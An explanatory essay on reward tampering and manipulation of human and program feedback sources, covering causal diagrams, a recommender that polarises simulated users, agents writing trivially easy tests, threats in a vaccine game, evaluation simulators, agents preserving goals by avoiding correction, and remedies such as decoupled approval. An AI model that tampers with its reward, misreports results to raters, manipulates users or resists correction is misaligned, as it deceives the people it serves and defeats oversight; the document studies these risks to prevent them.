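An agent in the grid can tamper with the reward function in two ways. Flipping a parameter tile changes the function directly. A real counterpart might involve a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could perhaps use it to set its own score. Avoiding the user interferes with the feedback that would have corrected the function. Everitt and colleagues call this *feedback tampering*, and also describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes a fake one that always gives maximum reward.

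Feedback tampering becomes possible when the agent acts while its reward function is still being learned. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) calls the human's feedback in this setting "an optimisation target". The agent has a path to influence its reward function if a person sends corrections every day, but not if that person's corrections went into a reward function finished last year.

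An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without changing the function or its training. To model this *input tampering*, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function receives only an observation O_t of the state. How the observation relates to the state depends on a further set of parameters, Θ^O, which the agent may be able to change. The tampering path is A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

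In the grid version, the agent has a camera that covers four squares, and the reward depends on the diamonds the camera shows in the goal area. On one tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to the camera's image. The highest observed reward comes from filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

The fakes also hinder the agent when it uses the same camera to find its way, because they hide things it needs to know. When the agent and the reward function have separate observations, that drawback disappears and the net incentive to tamper is stronger. Many rating arrangements seem to have this separation. The travel assistant reads the tool's error message but the customer reads only the reply, so the assistant can mislead the customer without losing any information itself.

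All three kinds of manipulation are possible with a human rater. If the assistant persuades a customer to expect less, it has changed how the customer turns a known outcome into a rating, which corresponds to changing the reward function. If the company trains a scoring model on customers' ratings and the assistant discourages unhappy customers from filling in the form, it has tampered with the feedback. If the assistant claims that a failed booking succeeded, it has falsified the input. Falsifying the input doesn't require a flaw in the rater's character, so it can also work on a program that scores the transcript without checking the airline's records.

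### Changing the label and changing the arrows

Suppose a diagram has a node labelled "program", with an arrow into it from the assistant's reply and an arrow out of it to the rating. Relabelling the node "human" doesn't change the result of the path test, which uses only the arrows. If the probabilities also stay the same, so does the incentive, because the probabilities linking an action to the signal are the source's response function.

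Researchers who use these diagrams mostly treat human and non-human sources of feedback alike. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that an advanced system would manipulate "its objective function (or human overseer)", and the same definition covers both. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) renamed the older "human simulator", a system that answers as its human judge would. They called it the "evaluation simulator" because they saw no reason to exclude non-human judges.

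In practice, though, replacing a program with a person usually changes the arrows too. The most obvious new arrows run from the agent's words to the rater's beliefs and mood, and from there to the rating. The diagram may have no counterpart to these arrows when the rater is a program that compares a booking reference with the airline's database, but it probably does when the rater is a language model that reads the whole conversation.

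Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, begin with a diagram of a recommender that includes only its recommendations, the recorded clicks and the rewards. They then describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics next. The diagram therefore lacks a node for what the user thinks. Because a user's opinions can change over time, adding this node also adds an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later opinions and another from those opinions to later clicks. These arrows create a path to reward through the user's opinions that was missing from the first diagram.

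For several of their remedies, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that no arrow runs from it back to the state of the world. A file on an isolated machine may come close to meeting this assumption, but a customer's opinions don't, because they affect more than clicks and ratings. Customers also act on them by cancelling a trip, picking another, or complaining to the airline. These actions can give an assistant reasons to influence customers even when its reward doesn't depend on their ratings. For example, an assistant rewarded by a program for each completed booking could still gain by talking customers into trips that are easier to book.

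Programs can have such arrows too. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might want to change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate, which would make sense if the others can inspect the function. A scoring program also affects the world if its results decide which customers receive refunds. Whether the source is human is a fair guide to which arrows to look for, but the modeler still has to check which ones exist.

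The person's place in the diagram is not always obvious. In the recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans, the reward function is a fixed program that turns clicks into numbers. The user belongs to the environment, and the system influences the user without changing the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "transition tampering", because it exploits how one state leads to the next, and they deny that it is a form of reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues were willing to count a similar case as reward tampering. Both diagrams have a path from the system's action through a person to the reward, so the disagreement is about what to call the possible incentive. The name matters for remedies because some methods that protect a reward function require that no arrow run from its hidden parameters to later states, and a recommender needs the arrow from the user's opinions to their clicks.

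### From a possible incentive to a learned policy

A path shows only that an incentive is possible, so Kasirzadeh and Evans define the possibility of user tampering separately from its use. User tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions. A system *exploits* it if its learned policy differs at all from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. The second definition compares two training runs, so it can be applied to a trained system without guessing its goals.

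They tested the idea with five simulated users and a recommender that shows each of them 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Posts from the opposing side make users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on posts from their own side to at most 75%. Showing this user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one therefore loses the recommender 0.3 expected clicks at first, but makes the user more likely to click on later left-wing posts. With 20 posts still to come, the recommender gains clicks overall if the right-wing post raises the chance of a click on each by more than 1.5 percentage points.

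The recommender learned to make that sacrifice. With left-wing users, it typically spent the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, then showed mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter despite their poor click rate, and afterwards got more clicks because of the polarisation it had caused. It tampered with every user except the centrist. The simulation is deliberately favourable to this result, since the researchers wrote the polarisation effect into the users and chose a simple learning algorithm that provably converges on the best policy. The result shows that an ordinary learner can find a path through the user when using it increases reward, but not that real users are so easy to polarise. The "users" were also a few lines of code, which illustrates the point about labels.

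In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used language models to test a prediction from a causal influence diagram. An agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the code, and its tests helped to determine the reward for the code. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from the first action through the tests to the later reward. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Their measured reward rose, while their performance on better, held-out tests stayed low. When the researchers cut the path by giving each action credit only for its immediate reward, the agents did not learn to write such easy tests. The agents' tests were automated, so the path didn't run through anyone's psychology.

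### Ward's analysis: a human with something to lose

Both examples have one agent and one source. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, consider a person who gives feedback to one AI system while a second system observes. The second system may have an incentive to manipulate that person to change what the first one learns.

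They illustrate this with a game about vaccines. There are two teams, each consisting of a human and an AI assistant, and there are two types of vaccine. A human with preference θ, a number between 0 and 1, values the result at

θ × N₁ + (1 − θ) × N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type created. Each human knows their own θ. The assistants don't, and have to infer it from what the humans say. The humans state which type they prefer, and then each assistant makes either 90 of one type or 50 of both.

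Suppose the assistant on the manipulating team can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines. It wants the other team's assistant to learn a different goal, so it threatens that team's human, whose best response is to give in and provide no truthful feedback. The causal path runs from the threat to the human's statement, then to what the other assistant learns and makes, and finally to the manipulator's reward.

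Ward and his co-authors propose building in an assumption that all humans want similar things, which they call the *shared value prior*. The other human's honest answer then contains information about the manipulator's own goal, and a threat would destroy that information. In the game, the assumption works if the two humans' values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 90 of type one is worth 90θ and making 50 of each is worth 50, so specialising in type one is better only if θ is above 5/9. If one human prefers type one and the other type two, their values lie on opposite sides of 1/2. If those values also differ by less than 1/18, both are within 1/18 of 1/2, so neither is above 5/9, which equals 1/2 + 1/18. The manipulator's assistant can therefore learn from an honest disagreement that it should make 50 of each. More generally, Ward and colleagues say that an agent will manipulate someone's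 action if that is more valuable than observing what the action would have been.

This depends on the manipulator remaining uncertain. Ward (2022) also published an informal version of the work on the Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah, whose question about identical feedback opened this inquiry, asked there whether the solution was temporary at best, since an agent that has learned all it can about its reward gains nothing more from honest answers and can start manipulating. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false. Ward agreed with much of this and was not sure he endorsed the shared value prior, but thought it was the right type of solution. He suggested that agents might stay uncertain for longer if the humans were also unsure or if the humans' preferences changed. The paper lists other problems, including that an agent might interrogate people to extract information.

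The informal version adds a result about learning from a person who might have been manipulated. If a manipulator can make its target behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on who the target is, then an observer can learn nothing about the target's preferences from the target's behaviour. This holds even if no manipulation took place, as long as the observer can't tell whether it did. Ward notes that real manipulators have less control, so the loss of information would usually be smaller.

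Humans matter in the vaccine game because the target is a decision-maker with interests of their own. A threat works on someone who would lose if it were carried out, and a fixed scoring program has nothing to lose. In a diagram, the program is a circle, while the human is a square with its own diamond. An AI judge pursuing a goal could be in the same position as the human, so the target must have interests but need not be human. The game also involves an incentive that comparing training signals would not reveal. The manipulator wants to change what somebody else's assistant learns, rather than get better marks from its target. It can do this only because the target also gives feedback to that assistant.

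### How far the diagrams can be trusted

The path test depends on someone drawing the diagram correctly. As the Alice and Bob example showed, leaving out a node can make a risky system look safe. Everitt and colleagues accept that the causal relationships must be known, but reply that they often follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. This is more convincing when the feedback comes from a scoring program, whose connections an engineer can list, than when it comes from a person. Even for a program, the diagram will omit any connection created by an undiscovered bug.

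The arrows also don't show how large an effect is. Flattery might raise one rater's marks by 0.01 and another's by 0.5, but the diagrams for the two raters would be identical. When a human and a program are both on a path to the reward, the diagram alone can't show which of them an agent has more reason to manipulate.

A diagram also doesn't determine what counts as tampering, which still depends on what the designers assumed. The path test gives the same result whether or not anyone interprets the parameter tiles in the grid as a reward function, but it can't distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation. For example, it can't distinguish an assistant that explains a delay honestly from one that invents an excuse, because both act through the customer's beliefs.

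The most serious limitation is that a diagram describes an objective, which the trained network may not pursue. Everitt and colleagues restrict their analysis to *outer alignment*, which concerns whether training rewards the right things, and leave aside whether the trained system adopts the goal it was rewarded for. Carey and colleagues similarly write that incentives predict behaviour "(imperfectly)", for an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it.

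Later theory connects the two more closely for very capable agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. A hidden condition determines which treatment works. As the condition becomes more or less common, an optimal agent switches treatments at the point where their expected results are equal, and one can use that point to calculate how effective the agent takes each treatment to be. In general, if an agent's choices stay within a small distance δ of the best possible under every local change to its environment, those choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that matters for its utility, with an error that shrinks to zero as δ does. If the rater affects the agent's reward, an agent this robust would presumably have to represent how its own actions influence the rater.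 No current system is known to perform this well under every local change, including changes it may never have met in training.

What an agent does with its knowledge of the rater depends on its goal, which the theorem takes as given. Friedl and colleagues drop that assumption. In their example, an agent learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, with a human engineer as judge. Suppose that the engineer's verdicts are right throughout training, but that the engineer would miss some subtle faults in harder code. An agent that says whether the code is correct then gets the same reward in training as one that says what the engineer would say, but after training their answers differ wherever the engineer would miss a fault. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well under every change, it may produce the second kind, the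 evaluation simulator. If the judge makes mistakes during training in a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that is optimal under all such changes is an evaluation simulator.

An evaluation simulator gives false answers where its judge would accept them. This is closer to gaming than to tampering, since the simulator need not do anything to the judge. The outcome depends on where the judge makes mistakes, so a program with the engineer's blind spots would pose the same problem. The proof that correct feedback may not be enough doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't apply to a method that favours honest agents for reasons other than their behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers might try to build such a method by examining the network's internal workings and using what they find as feedback.

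## Objectives that remove the motive to influence the source

Most of the agents discussed so far try to maximise whatever reward they will observe. Designers can change an agent's incentive to influence the source by giving it a different objective, while leaving the source and the channel as they are. Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent would do under five objectives in the grid where a user tile corrects a reversed reward function, with the same user and parameter tiles each time.

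| What the agent maximises | How it treats the user and the tiles | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| All the reward it will observe | Sets both parameters to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by today's function, planning around later changes to that function | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles | Rocks |
| Reward by today's function, planning as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor flips a tile | Diamonds |
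| The intended reward, with the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, if it knows the correction is trustworthy | Diamonds |
| Reward by the function the user would have set if the agent had simply gone to the user and stayed | Predicts the correction from earlier exploration | Diamonds |

This is compatible with the argument that identical signals produce identical agents, because that argument also held the learning algorithm fixed. But it means we can't tell whether an agent has a motive to influence the source just by knowing what the source is. The safer objectives also depend on conditions, many of which are harder to meet when the source is human.

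### Scoring the future by today's reward function

At step k, a standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over all later steps t,

where S_t and Θ_t are, as before, the state and the running reward function. *Current-reward-function optimisation* changes one subscript:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

A current-reward-function agent scores every future state with the reward function it has when it makes the plan. Suppose a customer would rate a slow connection 0.4 today, but 0.8 after a month of messages about how bad travel has become. A standard travel assistant scores the plan with the messages at 0.8. A current-reward-function assistant scores the connection at 0.4 with or without the messages, so it gains nothing by sending them. It also can't influence Θ_k, the parameters of the reward function it plans with, because they were fixed before it acted. Everitt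 and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing theoretical agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function.

The agent may still contradict itself over time. If its reward function changes at step 10, it pursues one goal before then and another afterwards. In the grid, it might push rocks into the goal area and later clear them out to make room for diamonds. This is called *time-inconsistency*, and an agent can deal with it in two ways.

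An agent that plans around later changes to its reward function has a reason to prevent them. Its current action can affect its next reward function, which affects its next action and therefore the future state that its current function scores. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their goals for this reason. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves a version of the claim, that an agent will not change its own utility function if it foresees the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current one. Both conditions matter, and common learning algorithms may lack one of them. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), model-free agents, which learn the value of actions without predicting future states, do not judge future scenarios by a current utility function. Q-learning, which values each action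 as if the best actions would follow it, does not predict how a modification would change later behaviour.

Goal preservation stops the agent from flipping the tiles, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid the user, because the user's correction also changes the function. A travel assistant of this kind would have a reason to keep a customer from becoming stricter, even though it has no incentive to inflate its ratings.

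The alternative is an agent that ignores later changes to its reward function. It chooses each action as if it will keep its current goal and control all its future actions. Its later actions will actually follow whatever reward function it has by then, but it doesn't plan for this, so it has no reason to encourage or resist a correction. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. When a human source's corrections are the main safeguard, the second design seems clearly better.

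### Where the assumptions fail

Both results require the reward function to be *private*, which a customer's opinions are not, because customers also act on them. The function must also be *state-based*, meaning that it may score the state of the world at a given time but not which reward function is running then. A customer who says "I wish I didn't mind delays so much" breaks this condition, because by today's standards they prefer a future in which those standards are different. The assistant then has a reason to change what the customer minds, even when it plans entirely by today's standards. People's wishes about their own wishes are common and often important. A careless programmer could also write a scoring function that breaks the condition, but an engineer can look for this in the code.

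Agents that plan around changes to their reward function need one more assumption, that the function is *uninformative* about how the world will develop. Otherwise an agent might alter the function just because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. An agent can learn a lot from people's reactions but very little from a scoring program that nobody watches. If engineers keep correcting the program, though, the agent can learn some of what they know from their corrections.

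A more practical difficulty is that the agent must use today's reward function to score states that have not happened. A company can run a copy of a scoring program on any number of imagined trips, but it can't copy a customer, so it would probably train a model on past ratings and have the agent use that model. The agent would then be optimising for a program's scores, and the customer would become a source of training data for that program.

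*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a working method for deep reinforcement learning. When a new experience brings a reward that the agent's model did not predict, the method trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with that experience and one without. It scores both policies with the agent's current estimate of reward and discards the experience if the policy trained with it scores lower. One test used a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while a diamond stays at +1. The ordinary learner exploited such flaws, but in this grid and six other tasks the modified learner performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

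If the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is never off by more than ε, the method is also guaranteed to reject every experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and to accept every one that would raise it by more than 2ε. To get a small ε, the learner needs some initial data free of reward hacking. Without that data, it did no better than the ordinary learner. In one grid, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting estimate can entrench bad preferences, and that the method will not reject an exploit to which the estimate already assigns a high value.

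These tests used switches, buttons and simulated sensors as sources. The researchers could produce clean data by removing the switch, but there is no obvious way to remove a customer's liking for flattery. If the early ratings already reward flattery, the method will treat it as part of the task. It might also reject an honest correction that scores badly by the agent's current values, which is the same problem as the agent avoiding the user in the grid.

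### Rigging what the agent learns

Another approach lets the agent expect, and even welcome, a change in its reward function, as long as it can't choose the result. Stuart Armstrong and three co-authors give the exact conditions for this in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. A child who adopts banking, the easier goal, gets a reward of 10, while one who adopts medicine gets 1.

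If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Such a learning process is *riggable*, meaning that the agent's policy affects the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

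A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about those facts. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ,

where h is everything the agent has done and observed. The history affects the probability of a reward function R only by showing which environment the agent is in. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, since asking either one then merely reveals what both think.

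Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it can then earn reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

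Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on the career problem. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, its goal gave the two careers equal weight, and under that goal it learned to collect the banker's money without ever asking. It valued this outcome at 4.9, but the value was slightly negative under the goal it would have learned from either parent.

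These definitions don't require the parents to be people. An agent that can choose which of two configuration files to load is in the same position as the child. But according to a remark at the end of the paper, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a serious drawback if the human was included to handle what the designers didn't foresee.

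### Learning the intended reward directly

One way to build an uninfluenceable process is to make the agent maximise the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ\*), although it never observes Θ\*. It starts with a probability for each candidate and updates by Bayes' rule whenever the user provides data D:

P(Θ\* | D) ∝ P(D | Θ\*) · P(Θ\*)

Changing what the user says doesn't change Θ\*, so a fake compliment has no value to such an agent. Under assumptions like those above, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative about Θ\*.

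This is usually what designers want, but it doesn't rule out an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. Whether the source is a person matters morally here. An agent can learn what a program rewards by reading the code or running it a million times, without harming the program. Trying to learn what a person rewards could lead to endless questions, surveillance or coercion.

The term P(D | Θ\*), the probability of what the user says given what they really want, is harder to specify. The agent can't learn it from experience because it never sees Θ\* to compare with the data, so the designers have to supply it. They commonly assume that people are roughly rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. This assumption may not hold for a user whom the agent has misled or worn down.

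Suppose the travel assistant thinks a customer is equally likely to care most about price or comfort, and its designers assume that customers state their real priority 90% of the time. The customer says "price", so the assistant becomes 90% confident that price matters most. But suppose the assistant had first talked at length about savings, and 90% of customers say "price" after such a talk whatever they care about. The answer then gives no information about the customer's priority, so the assistant's confidence should still be 50%.

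The assistant would not give the talk to get that answer, because it wrongly assumes that the talk has no effect on what people say. The motive returns if the designers let it learn what customers will say after such a talk but leave its interpretation of the answers unchanged. It could then steer itself towards whichever priority is easier to satisfy, which would make the process riggable. Engineers can often say exactly how a tampered program's output relates to its original settings, but nobody has a comparable account of how pressure changes a person's answers.

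### The reward function that would have resulted

In the other design, the agent maximises the reward function that *would* have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, regardless of what it actually does, so the question of how to interpret tampered data doesn't arise. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the message itself. If its goal is instead the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging a message, because the forgery is no evidence of what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

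This design requires the agent to predict the alternative history. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to do this if the process that produces the reward function is learnable and works the same way in the real and alternative histories. If a program gives the feedback, a company could test the agent's predictions by restoring a saved copy of the program and running the harmless policy on it. The company can't run this test on a customer, because it can't return a person to an earlier state. It could leave some customers without the assistant and see how their wishes develop, but this would describe an average customer, not the one whose wishes the assistant is supposed to serve.

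The design can also lead the agent to ignore valid corrections. If a user makes a correction in response to something the agent actually did, the user might never have made it under the harmless policy, so the agent may disregard it. Direct learning has a similar weakness, since an agent with a poor model of the user may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either design with an agent that ignores changes to its learning process. The user could then switch off the learning without resistance, and the agent would keep its current reward function.

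### Tampered inputs

None of this prevents an agent from feeding false inputs to a reward function that it leaves intact. The 2016 proof about self-modification covers changes to the utility function but not changes to its inputs.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. In the camera version of the grid, such a function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, goes right and then stops. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, such a function must exist, but anyone who could write it could more easily program the policy directly. A useful version would have to reward success however the agent achieved it. An agent that can replace the reward function can also escape any punishment the function would impose.

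Another remedy, proposed in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. If the agent's beliefs track the real diamonds, fake ones on its camera earn nothing. This requires that the observations sometimes reveal the truth and that the reward function can interpret the beliefs. For example, one network might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained one might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that missed the change would reward the opposite behaviour. The approach also depends heavily on accurate beliefs. When Opryshko and colleagues tested their method on a task where a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered, it worked only when they gave it a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

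Human raters can't easily use either remedy. A program can check a log of ten thousand actions, while a customer sees only the reply and perhaps a receipt. People also can't read a network's internal numbers without a tool that translates them, and the agent may be able to exploit errors in that tool.

### When the standard itself changes

Everitt and colleagues assume that Θ\* stays the same, which is doubtful for people even without an AI system. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how preferences change. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. They also judge a medical treatment differently when they hear its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. An agent whose only remaining motive is to ask people what they want can therefore still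 change what they want by asking.

AI systems also influence users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking AI can change how users see it, from a tool to a friend, and can make them want more AI companionship. Developers usually collect preferences in single interactions, which is when such systems seem most appealing.

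*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's standards as part of the situation that the agent can affect. Each state of mind θ, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, has its own reward function R_θ. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this −100 and rates the system doing nothing 10. After exposure he rates the theories 100. Over three steps, converting him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, so an agent that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him.

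Judging everything by Bob's initial standards would protect him, and Carroll and colleagues match this objective to the current-reward-function approach. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system with this objective keeps him one and pulls him back if he begins to have doubts. In another example, a person cooks with a robot and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. At first, the person cares about serving plates but not about delivering onions. A robot that optimizes for that initial preference has a reason to stop the person from ever delivering an onion, because they might come to like it.

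The kitchen example violates the privacy assumption because the person's preferences affect what the person does next. In a different kind of example, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An agent that serves his present ambition pushes him into poetry, and he comes to hate it. This change in his preferences didn't help the agent achieve its objective, so on Everitt and colleagues' definition the agent had no instrumental goal to cause it. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that includes side effects. They still count an incentive to influence, because every optimal policy changes Derek's preferences compared with doing nothing. A design that resembles the counterfactual one would judge outcomes by the preferences Derek would have had without the agent. That doesn't help him, because without the agent he would have kept his ambition.

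Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also give a reason to doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. They replace Bob with Diana, who is tired and resents her AI trainer's nudges but is glad of them once she has exercised. The states, actions and ratings are mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and perhaps ignore illegitimate ones, and whether a change is legitimate depends on why it happened.

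The same mathematics applies to a company that revises its scoring program every quarter, with versions of the program in place of states of mind. But the company can declare which version counts without harming the old ones, whereas no one has the authority to decide which of Bob's earlier and later selves counts.

The most cautious of the eight objectives requires the agent's policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. For Bob and Diana, only doing nothing qualifies. Kanwal and Tran object that this objective would often lead to inaction in practice, and that influence on preferences is neither avoidable nor always bad. They propose limiting the influence instead. One limit caps the conflict that a system may create between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the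 end, not much regret what happened. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments. The second limit has an obvious weakness, since Bob would look back on his conversion with approval. They also call for bounds on manipulation, and protecting someone like Bob would depend mostly on those bounds.

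## Approval feedback and decoupling

An agent with one of these safer objectives has a difficult task, such as scoring imagined futures by today's standards or predicting what a customer would have said if events had gone differently. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler approach that kept an ordinary learning algorithm and an ordinary rater but changed which action the rater evaluates.

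### The corrupt-feedback process

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) fully describes the formal setting, the *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. It combines the standard reinforcement learning model, including a true reward function for the intended task, with the feedback function δ and corruption function c from the ratings database example. In state s, the agent takes action a and submits query k. The action moves the world to a new state s′, and the agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).

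The agent never sees the true reward, which is used only to evaluate the agent afterwards. Designers choose δ, which can be a reward for the action just taken, a demonstration, or an assessment of some other action. Because c is part of the environment, designers don't choose it.

The source in this process can be "human, automated, or hybrid", and the notation is the same for all three. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the function that computes the feedback is no different from altering its output at every step, provided that the agent observes the same feedback. That is close to the claim that only the response function matters. Most of their examples involve manipulating people, but in one, an AI system running a trading firm subtly changes the program that computes the firm's net profit. Nobody notices for a long time, because the firm's assets are hard to value and selling them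 regularly to check would be expensive. Kumar and colleagues think tampering is especially likely when feedback depends on a large, complicated system that is hard to check, and they count a person as one such system.

### Approval and the two formal incentives

*Approval feedback* is a rating of a single action that takes the action's long-term consequences into account. When the travel assistant asks a customer for passport details, the immediate reward might be zero because it has not booked anything yet. An approver who knows that the booking needs those details would still rate the question highly. The ratings don't have to measure anything exactly, as long as the approver rates better actions higher.

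Since the rating already takes the future into account, the agent can be *myopic*, choosing each action for its immediate rating and ignoring later ones. This removes one reason to manipulate, because a myopic assistant gains nothing by making a customer easier to please next week. It can still gain by influencing the rating of its current action.

Uesato and colleagues define two incentives for such an agent. Let

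R_s(θ) = E[δ(s, k)], with k drawn from the policy π_θ in state s.

This is the average true approval of what the policy would do in that state. A learning algorithm has an *aligned update incentive* if, in every state and at every step,

R_s(θ̄_{t+1}) ≥ R_s(θ_t),

where θ̄_{t+1} is the average of the new parameters over all the random draws in the update. It has an *aligned convergence incentive* if its policies π_t approach, with probability 1, a policy that picks the most approved action in every state.

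Both definitions use the true approval δ, although the algorithm sees only the corrupted version, and neither refers to anything the agent wants. The update incentive is an average, so a single unlucky step can push the agent towards tampering even when the incentive is aligned.

### Taking one action and asking about another

If a person rates each proposed action before the agent carries it out, the action can't affect its own rating. But this is impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

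*Decoupled approval* gets a similar benefit without the wait. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks for feedback on the other. The policy-gradient version repeats these steps:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k independently from π_θ.
3. Take a, and receive the rating d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
4. Set new θ = old θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π_θ(k | s).

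If the query k is always the same as the action a, this is ordinary approval training. With decoupling, the only differences are that the rating makes k more or less likely, and that a, the action that could have corrupted the rating, is drawn separately.

The proof that this works needs an assumption about the corruption, namely that it adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the query was about:

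c(s′, k, d) = d + c_{s′}

The offset c_{s′} can be as large as we like, and it can depend on the action taken, because that action helped to produce s′. Leaving out the step size α, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) · ∇ log π(k | s)]
= E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because s′ depends on a, and a is independent of k. Its second factor is zero, since probabilities always add up to 1:

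The expected gradient of log π(k | s) is zero because the probabilities π(k | s) sum to 1 over all k: E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The average update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval. In ordinary training the product can't be separated, because the update reinforces the same action that caused the offset.

### A worked example

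Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. True approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 5 to the next rating. Let p be the probability that the agent tampers.

| Training | Average rating for work | Average rating for tampering | Work's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Decoupled, bonus on every query | 1 + 5p | 5p | 1 |
| Decoupled, bonus only on queries about tampering | 1 | 5p | 1 − 5p |

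Ordinary training compares a score of 5 for tampering with a score of 1 for work, so it pushes the agent towards tampering. With decoupling, the agent is tampering with probability p whichever action it asks about, so both average scores rise by 5p and work stays ahead by 1. An agent that tampers half the time would receive average scores of 3.5 for work and 2.5 for tampering, and training would still push it towards work.

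The last row violates the assumption in the proof. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it can raise the feedback specifically for queries about that action. The agent now gets the bonus only when it both tampers and asks about tampering, so tampering gets more feedback on average when 5p > 1, or p > 0.2. Training makes tampering rarer below that threshold and more common above it, where each increase adds to tampering's advantage.

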